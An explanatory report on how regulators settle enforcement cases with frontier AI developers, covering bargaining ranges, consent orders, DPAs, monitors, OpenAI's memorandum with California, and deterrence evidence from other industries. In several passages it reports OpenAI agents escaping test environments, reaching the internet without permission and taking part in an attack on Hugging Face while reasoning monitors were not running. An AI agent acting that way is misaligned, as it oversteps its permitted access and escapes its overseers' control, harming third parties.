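Few cases against large companies reach a judgment. Most end in a negotiated settlement, sometimes before the authority has filed anything and sometimes just before trial. A settlement can put new safeguards in place years before a court would rule, but its value depends on what the authority gives up in return.

### Why both sides settle

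Suppose the developer with a turnover of $20 billion faces a 50% chance of the maximum EU fine, $600 million, and would spend $30 million defending itself. Fighting the case would cost it $330 million on average, so it will pay up to that amount to settle. The regulator would win $300 million on average but spend $10 million on the case, so it will accept $290 million or more. Any payment between $290 million and $330 million leaves both sides better off than litigation would.

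A settlement in that range keeps the expected sanction at roughly $300 million. If the regulator accepts $100 million to get a quick result, it cuts the sanction to about a third, and other developers will notice. Suppose a violation is worth $100 million to a developer and the regulator opens a case against two violators in five. If cases settle for $310 million, a violator pays $124 million on average, more than it gained, but if they settle for $100 million, it pays only $40 million on average and comes out $60 million ahead.

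Regulators have understandable reasons to settle for too little. Officials don't keep the fine, they need their staff for other cases, and a defeat in court would set a bad precedent. The company may also offer to change its testing immediately, which could protect the public better than a larger fine in four years. Those changes cost money, so they count towards the sanction, but only if the company wouldn't have made them anyway. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack without being ordered to, so a settlement that required the same safeguards would add little.

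The bargaining range exists because litigation would cost the two sides a combined $40 million. It disappears if they disagree much about who would win. A developer that puts the regulator's chances at 40% instead of 50% will pay no more than $270 million, which is less than the regulator will accept. On these figures, a gap of about seven percentage points would prevent a deal. Neither side has a record of penalties under the frontier AI statutes to guide it, so the first cases may be harder to settle than later ones.

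Developers still have reasons to settle. A trial could expose their internal messages, and a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, would probably pay extra to resolve a pending case.

### The main forms

| | Who agrees to it | What a judge does | What becomes public | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assurance of voluntary compliance** | The company and a state attorney general | Varies by state; some require a court filing | Usually the text | Varies; in Texas, the breach is initial evidence that the company broke consumer law |
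| **Agency consent order** | The company and the agency | Nothing, unless a dispute follows | At the FTC, the complaint and the order | At the FTC, penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |
| **Court consent order** | The company, the authority and a judge | Reviews and approves the deal | Normally the complaint and the order | Contempt of court |
| **Commitments decision (AI Act)** | The company offers, the Commission decides | Nothing, unless someone challenges the decision | Article 93 sets no rule | Probably a fine, though the wording is unclear |
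| **DPA** | The company and the prosecutor | Approves a pause in the deadline for trial | The charges, and normally the agreement | The prosecution resumes |
| **NPA** | The company and the prosecutor | Nothing | Often the agreement, at the prosecutor's choice | The prosecutor can file charges |

An assurance of voluntary compliance is a written promise that ends a state investigation, often before anyone sues. Texas accepted one in 2024 from Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, and the company paid no penalty. McDermott Will & Emery's *AI and the Law* reports that the state had accused Pieces of making false and misleading statements about how accurate and safe its products were.

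At the FTC, staff negotiate the text of a consent order and the company signs it. The commissioners then vote on it, publish it and take public comments for 30 days before making it final. In its settlement, DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits, according to McDermott Will & Emery. The commissioners can later cancel an order themselves, but an agency that wants to drop a consent order issued by a court has to ask the judge. Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, settled with the FTC in 2024 over fake consumer reviews, and the agency, under new leadership, set the order aside in December 2025.

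When the Commission makes a developer's commitments binding under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also declare that it has no further grounds for action. This power covers only commitments to reduce a systemic risk, so it doesn't obviously suit a developer that withheld documents. It is also unclear whether breaking a commitment is itself grounds for a fine. The fining clause covers failure to carry out a measure the Commission requested, and a developer could argue that a commitment it volunteered was not requested. The Commission could instead fine the developer for the underlying breach of the Act. EU competition law expressly allows fines for broken commitments. In 2013 the Commission used that power to fine Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer some Windows users a choice of web browser, as it had promised.

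The Commission had announced no Article 93 commitments by early December 2026. The closest European example comes from consumer law. The Italian Competition Authority investigated whether three chatbot companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Turkish operator of Nova AI, had properly warned users about "hallucinations", the false answers that chatbots sometimes give. It closed all three cases in return for commitments, without finding a violation or imposing a fine, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, as Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* explains. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before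 they risked fines. A commitment to keep agents inside a test environment would be much harder to verify than a warning that anyone can see on a website.

In a criminal case, prosecutors decide whether to offer a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or a non-prosecution agreement based partly on whether the company reported the problem itself, cooperated and fixed it. In a DPA the company normally accepts a detailed statement of facts, which prosecutors can use against it if the deal fails. Most agreements also let the prosecutor alone decide whether the company has broken them.

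### The clauses that decide what a settlement is worth

As of early December 2026, no public authority was known to have settled a safety case with a frontier developer. However, a settlement about hiring shows how the usual clauses work. OpenAI signed the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* on 3 August 2026. Investigators believed that OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig had discriminated against American workers while sponsoring foreign employees for permanent residence. The companies required applications for these jobs to be sent by post but accepted online applications for other jobs. OpenAI denied the findings.

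The two companies agreed to pay $1.2 million to the Treasury and set aside up to $2 million for workers who lost out. Fewer than ten jobs were at issue, according to the US Department of Justice's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. The maximum total of $3.2 million is therefore more than $320,000 per job, and more than three times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

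The label on a payment also affects its cost after tax. American companies generally can't deduct a penalty from their taxable profits, but they can usually deduct money that the agreement identifies as restitution or as the cost of complying with the law. At the federal rate of 21%, a $100 million compliance programme can cost a developer $79 million after tax.

The conduct terms probably matter more for AI safety than the money. A good conduct term sets a fixed rule where the company previously relied on its own judgement and got it wrong. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the company's cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on those tests. A settlement could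 require the company to stop a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to start no test with safeguards removed unless the monitoring works.

Conduct terms could also make a voluntary promise binding. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys outside the company. A settlement could hold OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework and require it to ask the authority before weakening it.

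A monitor would check whether the company kept these promises. The company normally pays the monitor, so the authority needs a say in who is chosen. At a frontier developer, the monitor would need the agents' logs, access to the test environments and the right to question staff. A settlement could also have the monitor assess OpenAI's safeguards and its internal investigation, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed to leave out. The hiring agreement has no monitor. Instead, OpenAI sends its recruitment policies to the Justice Department for approval and reports every six months. That works because the department understands hiring law, but few agencies could judge a containment system without outside help.

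A reporting duty could cover many more incidents than SB 53 does, such as every case in which an agent leaves its test environment, even if no one is hurt. The duty would have to define the event precisely for the company's counts to be meaningful, and it should also require the company to keep its logs. The hiring agreement, by contrast, ends any duty to preserve documents for the case because neither side expects litigation.

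In the release, the authority gives up its claims, and a careless release can harm the public more than a low penalty does. The Justice Department released OpenAI only from the matters in five numbered investigations, up to the date of the agreement. California could similarly limit its release to claims over the Hugging Face attack and a list of other named incidents. If it instead released every claim about loss of control up to the date of signing, it would give up claims over incidents it did not know about. It could reduce that risk by making the release void if OpenAI had failed to disclose anything important.

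Companies resist making an admission because it would make it easier for this authority or someone else to prove a later case. OpenAI admitted nothing in the hiring agreement.

That agreement lasts three years, while FTC orders typically last 20. A term long enough to change a company's habits will span many generations of AI models, so precise technical requirements will go out of date. The hiring agreement addresses a similar problem by requiring the parties to amend it if the Labor Department changes its rules. A safety settlement could have the monitor propose new technical standards every six months and have a judge or the authority decide any dispute.

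The value of a settlement's other promises depends on the penalty for breaking them. If the Justice Department thinks OpenAI has broken the hiring agreement, it must notify the company and give it 30 days to fix the problem before going to court. A first breach may therefore carry no penalty. That is reasonable for a late report, but an escaped agent can do serious damage in a weekend. New York and Connecticut took a firmer approach when they settled a data breach case with a children's health network and its technology supplier in October 2026. The companies paid about $2.7 million and will owe another $1.3 million if either violates the terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Deterring a frontier developer would take a much larger sum. If breaking a promise saved it $100 million and it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the agreed payment would have to exceed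 $400 million.

### How closely a judge looks at the deal

Federal judges have little power to reject a settlement for being too lenient. In 2011 Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC alleged that the bank had misled investors about mortgage securities it was betting against. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal because, without proven or admitted facts, he couldn't tell whether it served the public.

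An appeals court overruled him in *SEC v. Citigroup* (2014). It held that a judge should ask whether a consent order is fair and reasonable and, if it includes an injunction, whether it would harm the public interest. The judge mainly checks that the order is lawful and clear, that it resolves the claims in the complaint and that the parties didn't collude. The court expressly dropped "adequacy" from the test, so a judge could hardly reject the $100 million settlement in the earlier example merely because the expected fine was $300 million.

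Judges have even less power over a DPA. Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, sold aircraft parts to Iran, Sudan and Burma in breach of American sanctions, and in 2014 it agreed to pay $21 million. Judge Richard Leon rejected the deal as far too lenient, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals. In *United States v. Fokker* (2016), an appeals court held that he had overstepped, because the Constitution leaves charging decisions to the executive branch. A judge can check that a DPA is meant to give the company time to prove its good conduct, and not just to get around the deadline for trial, but can't reject it because the charges or terms seem too lenient.

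The same limits can apply after a company breaks a deal. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had violated its 2021 DPA over the 737 Max, an airliner whose two crashes killed 346 people. The department later gave Boeing an NPA instead of taking it to trial. In November 2025 the judge disagreed that dismissing the case served the public interest, but he dismissed it because he didn't think he had the power to refuse.

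British judges have more control. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, prosecutors must persuade a judge twice, first at a preliminary hearing and again once they have agreed the final terms. The judge must find that the DPA is in the interests of justice and that its terms are "fair, reasonable and proportionate", and must give reasons. If prosecutors think the company has broken the agreement, a judge decides whether it has. The British system covers only listed economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, so Parliament would have to extend it before prosecutors could use it for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

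In the EU, nobody has to approve a commitments decision in advance, but outsiders harmed by it can sometimes get it overturned in court. In 2020 the Court of Justice annulled a competition decision that made the film studio Paramount's promises binding, because the Commission had not properly protected the contractual rights of the broadcaster Canal+. If a developer promised the Commission that it would withdraw a model, a business whose contract with the developer depended on that model might make a similar argument.

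### OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California

The closest thing to a safety settlement with a frontier developer is an agreement about OpenAI's corporate structure. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI since it was founded, and in 2024 the company planned to end that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. California's review lasted a year and a half and included "extensive negotiations", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

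On 27 October 2025 the two sides signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. California hadn't accused OpenAI of a violation, so this wasn't a settlement in the usual sense. But OpenAI did make binding promises to avoid a fight with an enforcer, including these on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the new company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
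- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the new company but can attend all its board meetings.
- OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce the risks to teenagers and others.

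Senior staff must also meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a move of the headquarters out of the state. Notice of a headquarters move does nothing for safety, but Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he won. An authority negotiating a settlement can accept weaker public protection in exchange for something else it wants more.

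The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree. Either party can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum sets no penalty for breach and provides for no monitor. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the corporate transactions that require notice. To enforce a safety promise, the state would have to prove a breach and ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Bonta's agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information. If it hadn't, he could try to reopen the restructuring, but unwinding it after investors had relied on it would be very difficult.

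These terms also have a more basic weakness: they govern who makes safety decisions and what those people may consider, but set no standard for testing. To show that the Hugging Face attack involved a breach, California would need evidence that directors had put profit first or that the company had bypassed the committee. If managers were careless but considered only the mission, they may not have broken any of the terms.

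The committee has used some of its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had held up other models "many other times". He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", finds this encouraging but says that details are missing about when and why the committee acted. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. By September, OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director that the memorandum required within a year. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes.

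Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Drecksler, 2026, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*). The regular meetings may have helped with that, but they didn't give him the records he wanted. The memorandum obliges OpenAI to provide "timely information about its operations" in connection with the meetings, but it doesn't give him a right to demand particular documents. He served a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) doesn't mention the memorandum.

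Nor does the introduction to the California Attorney General's November complaint. The state relied on consumer protection and nuisance law, which let it seek penalties and specific changes to OpenAI's testing. It could still ask to add a claim that OpenAI broke the memorandum, since it sued in the court that the memorandum names for disputes. The easiest claim might be that OpenAI broke its promise of timely information, because the state knows what information it received and would not need to find out what the directors were thinking.

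### Settling with several authorities

The memorandum could not prevent that suit because it contains a clause headed "No impact on any other case". Herszenhorn and Ghaffary (2025), in *Musk's lawyer vows continued legal battle to unwind OpenAI restructuring*, reported that the same clause let Musk's case go ahead. Even without such a clause, an authority can normally give up only its own claims. Delaware therefore issued a separate Statement of No Objection for the restructuring, with its own conditions. Most of them match California's, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), but matching wording does not let one state enforce a promise made to the other.

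The problem is larger in litigation. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida had already sued in June and California followed in November, so OpenAI could face ten separate negotiations. A federal non-prosecution agreement wouldn't stop Arizona's criminal investigation, because the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence still lets a state and the federal government each bring a case. In Europe, a commitments decision would close the Commission's case under the AI Act but leave privacy and consumer regulators free to act.

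Possible claims by other authorities can also raise the amount a developer will pay to settle. Suppose that losing to one regulator would give others the evidence to win a further $80 million. A 50% chance of losing then adds $40 million to the most the developer in the first example will pay, raising it from $330 million to $370 million. The developer will pay the extra $40 million only if settling keeps the evidence from the other authorities, because otherwise they could still win the $80 million.

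Authorities can avoid some of this by negotiating together. Crowell & Moring reported that a coalition of 18 attorneys general reached a single $664 million settlement with Snap Finance, a consumer lender, in October 2026. A joint deal gives the company more certainty, so the company can justify a higher payment. It also prevents the company from offering each state a little less than the last. But the states have to agree on terms first. The eight states suing over ChatGPT have overlapping complaints, so they would find this easier than California, which mainly wants to change tests that ChatGPT's users never see.

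## Evidence on whether settlement deters

A settlement can deter both the company that signs it and other companies that see what it cost, but it doesn't always do both. A monitor inside OpenAI might prevent another escape there without changing anything at Anthropic. A very large payment might alarm every other developer but leave the payer's own test environments no more secure than before.

No frontier developer is known to have signed a safety settlement, so all the evidence comes from other industries, mostly from paper mills, banks, social networks and an aircraft manufacturer.

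### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers can count only the violations that somebody detects. If a company's recorded violations fall after it settles, it may have improved, it may have become better at hiding them, or the authority may have stopped looking. According to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*, the US Justice Department publicly resolved 104 corporate criminal cases in 2024 and 74 in 2025. This 29% drop does not show that corporate crime fell by 29%. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) documented an earlier fall in prosecutions and penalties, around the time of policy changes in 2017 and 2018 that softened the impact of prosecution on companies. A company that had settled in 2015 therefore faced less risk of a second case, whether or not its behavior had improved.

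The companies that settle also differ from those that don't. According to *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), prosecutors use DPAs and NPAs in about 13% of federal corporate cases, but in more than half of those against listed companies. A large company has more employees who might break a rule and more regulators watching it, so it will probably have a worse record later. But prosecutors prefer to settle with companies that confess and cooperate, which may already be improving. The first bias makes settlement look less effective as a deterrent and the second makes it look more effective, and nobody knows which is larger.

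### Fines and consent orders at paper mills

The best study of how enforcement affects other companies is Shimshack and Ward (2005), *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, which followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. It avoids much of the detection problem because each mill had to send its regulator a monthly report on two common pollutants in its wastewater, which showed violations even when no inspector had visited. Just under half of the mills exceeded their limits at least once.

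In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. For example, if 2% of mills had been breaking their limits each month, one more fine would have cut that to about 0.7%. Mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that had. They seem to have taken the fine as evidence that the regulator would carry out its threats.

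Formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect. These included notices of noncompliance, administrative orders and consent orders, the type of settlement that an American agency might offer a frontier developer. There may still have been an effect too small for the data to reveal. The comparison is also between actions with and without a fine, not between litigation and settlement. The result suggests that a settlement needs a substantial payment to deter other companies.

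The mills reported their own pollution, so a mill that feared a fine might have falsified its figures instead of cleaning its water. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. Employees could also go to prison for falsifying reports. Only eight of the 23 regulators in the sample imposed any fines for these pollutants, which weakens the estimate because it depends on what happened in a few places.

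*When and Why Do Plants Comply* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If AI companies behave similarly, OpenAI or Google would respond more to a formal case than to an inspection.

### How many settling companies offend again

Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) found 38 corporations that had signed a DPA or NPA and later faced another federal criminal case, 24 of which received at least one more such agreement. The Justice Department rarely punished a company for breaking the first agreement. Progressive Charlestown's *Sweet Deals for Corporate Wrongdoers* (2019), which summarizes the report, gives seven examples, of which only UBS, Barclays and the Norwegian engineering firm Aibel faced full prosecution.

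Public Citizen, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, concluded that these agreements don't prevent reoffending. The count of 38 can't support that conclusion on its own, because it depends on how many companies had settled and how long ago. Alexander and Cohen (2015), in *The evolution of corporate criminal settlements*, counted 11 settled criminal cases against public companies in 1997 and about four times as many in 2011. As more companies settle, the number of repeat offenders will grow even if each company is no more likely to reoffend.

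*Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* (Shirley, 2023), a working paper, covers 212 deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements and guilty pleas by listed American companies between 2001 and 2018. Of the roughly 184 companies involved, 22 (about 12%) appear more than once. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, gave a similar range of 10% to 20%, but for the share of significant new cases that involved a company with an earlier case.

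The percentage would be far higher if it included regulatory violations. The average company in Gallo and colleagues' sample committed 46 violations of all kinds during the study period.

Judging whether 12% is good or bad requires comparing it with the rate for similar companies that pleaded guilty to similar crimes in the same years. Both groups would need the same amount of time to reoffend, and the count should include only crimes that began after the first case ended, so that an old crime discovered late isn't mistaken for a new one. The rate for similar companies that nobody prosecuted would also help, since some large companies would have had a criminal case in that period anyway.

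### Companies that settled and companies that pleaded guilty

Shirley attempted part of this comparison. She measured how the yearly likelihood of misconduct changed after each company's first case, and compared the change after a DPA or NPA with the change after a guilty plea. The table shows her estimates in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change she couldn't distinguish from zero. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both kinds of case had the same effect.

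| Later misconduct | After a DPA or NPA | After a guilty plea | Probability of the gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal crime, all companies** | −14 | +2* | 4% |
| **Federal crime, companies first prosecuted for financial crimes** | −18 | −21* | 89% |
| **Accounting case by the SEC, all companies** | −8 | 0* | 12% |
| **Accounting case by the SEC, financial crimes** | −10 | +8* | Under 1% |
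| **Regulatory violation, all companies** | +7 | 0* | 12% |
| **Regulatory violation, financial crimes** | +9 | +15 | 31% |

Shirley reads these results as limited evidence that DPAs deter serious misconduct, but not ordinary regulatory violations. The evidence on serious misconduct is weak because the advantage over guilty pleas on later crime disappears among companies first prosecuted for financial crimes, where the two groups are most alike. The groups differ much more in the full sample, where 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in guilty pleas, 38 of the 43 foreign bribery cases ended in a DPA or NPA, and the companies with DPAs or NPAs were much larger. The finding on regulatory violations is no firmer, since the data can't clearly establish whether the two groups differ in either sample.

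The fall itself is also hard to measure. Every company is in the sample because it had committed a crime, so its record would probably have looked better afterwards whatever prosecutors did. Shirley left at least two years for later crimes to come to light, but she estimates that punishment typically comes two to four years after misconduct ends, so some crimes committed near the end of the period are missing. She describes her results as associations because prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one type of settlement over another.

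None of this evidence measures how other companies respond. *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024) examined more than ten years of DPAs and NPAs in foreign bribery cases and found that prosecutors consistently set the payment below the low end of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. This is a reason to expect a weak response, because a company that watches these cases would learn to expect to pay less than the guidelines indicate.

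Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, examined whether crime rose as prosecution became less likely and fines became larger. Since nobody can count undetected crimes, they used banks' reports of suspicious transactions, consumer complaints about financial firms and whistleblower tips to the SEC. These measures rose overall, as one would expect if settlements deterred less than prosecutions. But people also complain more as they learn where to complain, so the rise is only suggestive.

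### Facebook's two orders

In the statistics, a second violation counts as a failure of the first settlement. But individual cases show that a settlement can fail to prevent a second violation and still make it possible to punish that violation.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. Among other things, Facebook had told people they could restrict their information to friends, while apps those friends used could still collect it. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. The order carried no fine, but it required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, set up a privacy programme and have an outside assessor check the programme every two years for 20 years.

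In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. Facebook estimated that this had affected up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz but had a friend who did. The problem closely resembled the one in the FTC's original complaint. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, to settle charges that it had broken the order. It also agreed to set up a board committee on privacy and to have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify compliance.

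The 2012 order failed as prevention, and the outside checks failed too. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned of the misuse of data in December 2015.

The 2012 order made Facebook's second violation much easier to punish. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so without the order it would probably have had to accept another set of promises. It is less clear whether $5 billion was enough to deter further violations. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it released Facebook from claims about breaches of the order that the FTC might not yet know about. Facebook's share price rose on the day the amount leaked. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of breaking its privacy obligations again. Meta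 denied this and challenged the agency's procedure in court.

### Twitter's two orders

Hackers twice took administrative control of Twitter in 2009, and the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its security. The settlement order of March 2011 again carried no fine. It barred Twitter from misleading people about how it protected their information and required a security programme with regular outside assessments.

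From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use this information to target them. More than 140 million users provided their details. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and paid $150 million in May 2022, about 3% of its 2021 revenue.

Twitter's second violation was a broken promise about privacy, which had little to do with the weak passwords behind the first case. The FTC could punish it only because the 2011 order covered misleading statements about privacy as well as security. But the FTC did not obtain a penalty until nine years after the violation began, and Twitter benefited from the data for six of those years.

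The second order may have worked better. Twitter signed it five months before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. According to a letter the FTC's chair sent to Congress in 2024, Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's internal systems, and experienced security employees limited the access because of the order. The FTC obtained the order and so has an interest in showing that it mattered, but the letter is a rare description of how a settlement can change a decision inside a company. In its account, employees who already wanted to be careful could point to a legal duty when their new owner disagreed.

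### Boeing's broken agreement

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that employees had misled the FAA about the flight-control software linked to the two 737 Max crashes. The company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and to improve its programme for preventing fraud. It did not have to accept an independent monitor.

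On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. In May prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), by the lawyer for some of the victims' families, says the blowout exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations. But the blowout is less closely connected to the agreement than this suggests. The agreement mainly concerned fraud, and the panel came off after workers had failed to replace its bolts.

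At this stage the agreement had made Boeing much easier to punish. Prosecutors could return to the original charge, with Boeing's signed admission as evidence, and didn't have to show that the blowout was a crime. By July the company had agreed to plead guilty.

Judge Reed O'Connor then rejected the plea in December 2024 because it required the department to consider its diversity policies when it selected a monitor, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Concrete Standard of Judicial Review for Corporate Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2025) explains. After President Trump took office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and offered a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) in May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay a new $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families, and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds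 Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Prosecutors defended the deal by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then face no further punishment (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). This argument is hard to reconcile with the usual case for a deferred prosecution agreement, that the company's admission makes a later conviction very likely. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed "to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

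Some of the families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had failed to consult them. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected their challenge on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, 2026, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*). Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families had supported the deal. In May, Boeing and the Justice Department opposed a rehearing by the full court (Chiem, 2026, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*). In August, a Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the blowout (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

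Boeing's case is the clearest failure of the three. The 2021 agreement gave prosecutors a strong threat, but when they could have carried it out three years later, they settled for a second agreement. *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* helps explain how this can happen. A company that signs a DPA gains the option to break it later, and that option can become more valuable if the threat of prosecution weakens as witnesses forget, prosecutors leave and governments change. Boeing benefited from the delay, though it may not have planned it.

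A company with an earlier DPA doesn't necessarily face a higher fine if it is later convicted of a new crime. *Close the Sentencing Guideline Gap for Corporate Convictions*, a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, points out that the federal sentencing guidelines recommend larger fines for companies with earlier convictions, but not for those with earlier DPAs or NPAs.

### What monitors change

Gallo and colleagues carried out the most informative study of monitors. They examined 193 DPAs and NPAs that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. They compared how violations changed at companies with and without a monitor, and found 18% to 25% fewer violations at the monitored companies while the monitor was on site, or about 8 to 12 fewer per company. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

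The companies in the two groups had similar trends before their agreements, and the result held when the researchers matched them by size, governance and the wording of the agreement. The researchers also checked whether regulators relax when a monitor is present, and found no drop in inspections among companies that the Environmental Protection Agency inspects. Prosecutors choose which companies get a monitor, so some hidden difference between the groups could explain part of the result, but it would not easily explain why companies return to old habits after the monitor leaves.

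Monitored companies also talked more about ethics and compliance in their calls with investors, but this faded too. The increase lasted longer when the monitor had served as a monitor before or stayed for a longer term. Executives can change how they talk more easily than how they work, so the calls are weak evidence of a change in culture.

Gallo and colleagues estimate that the direct cost of a monitor is about 2% of a company's net income. Monitored companies also produced fewer and less valuable patents, and the decline continued after the monitor left.

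Shirley found no significant extra effect of monitors on later federal crimes. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Gallo and colleagues counted violations of all kinds, which are far more common than federal crimes, and looked separately at the period when a monitor was present. A monitor may well catch late filings and unsafe equipment without much affecting whether a senior manager pays a bribe.

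*Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (Arlen and Kahan, 2017) argues on theoretical grounds that prosecutors impose such reforms too widely. If a company's owners would lose from a crime and its managers share their interests, a large enough fine should persuade the company to fix the problem in its own way. Imposed reforms make sense when managers personally gained from tolerating the crime or from weak checks, because the company pays the fine while the managers keep the benefit. The reforms must also change what those managers gain. Under this test, a prosecutor would want to know why OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July. If staff misjudged a technical risk, a monitor may add little beyond expertise. If managers stood to gain from finishing the tests on time and nobody could overrule them, an outsider with the power to stop a test would address the cause.

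### Which findings carry over to frontier AI

The paper mill result probably applies best to frontier developers. The victims of water pollution are mostly third parties, as Hugging Face was, so the mills were responding to the regulator rather than to angry customers. Frontier developers also watch each other at least as closely as paper mills do. A first penalty against one developer would give the others their first real evidence of their own risk of being penalized.

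But developers can also learn from a first penalty that violations are cheap. When a mill was fined, its neighbours learned that their regulator was willing to act, and the fine was presumably large enough to matter to them. If California's first SB 53 case ended in a $1 million settlement, other developers would learn that the state was willing to act and that they could easily afford the penalty. The spillover in the mill study was also among plants with the same regulator. A settlement with the European Commission might have a similar effect on every developer in Europe, but developers could infer little from an Arizona settlement about what Texas would do.

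A penalty equal to Facebook's as a share of revenue, 9%, would cost a large developer with $70 billion in revenue $6.3 billion. That is three times the AI Act's maximum fine for breaching its rules on general-purpose models. The FTC could reach that figure only by counting a great many violations of an order, and it has no safety order against a frontier developer.

The biggest difference between AI and social media is time. Seven years passed between Facebook's first order and its penalty, and 11 between Twitter's. An AI company would have replaced its models many times by then, and some of the harm might be irreversible. An order that mainly serves to make a second violation punishable is therefore less useful in AI than it was in social media, unless the penalty for a breach is fixed in advance and quick to collect.

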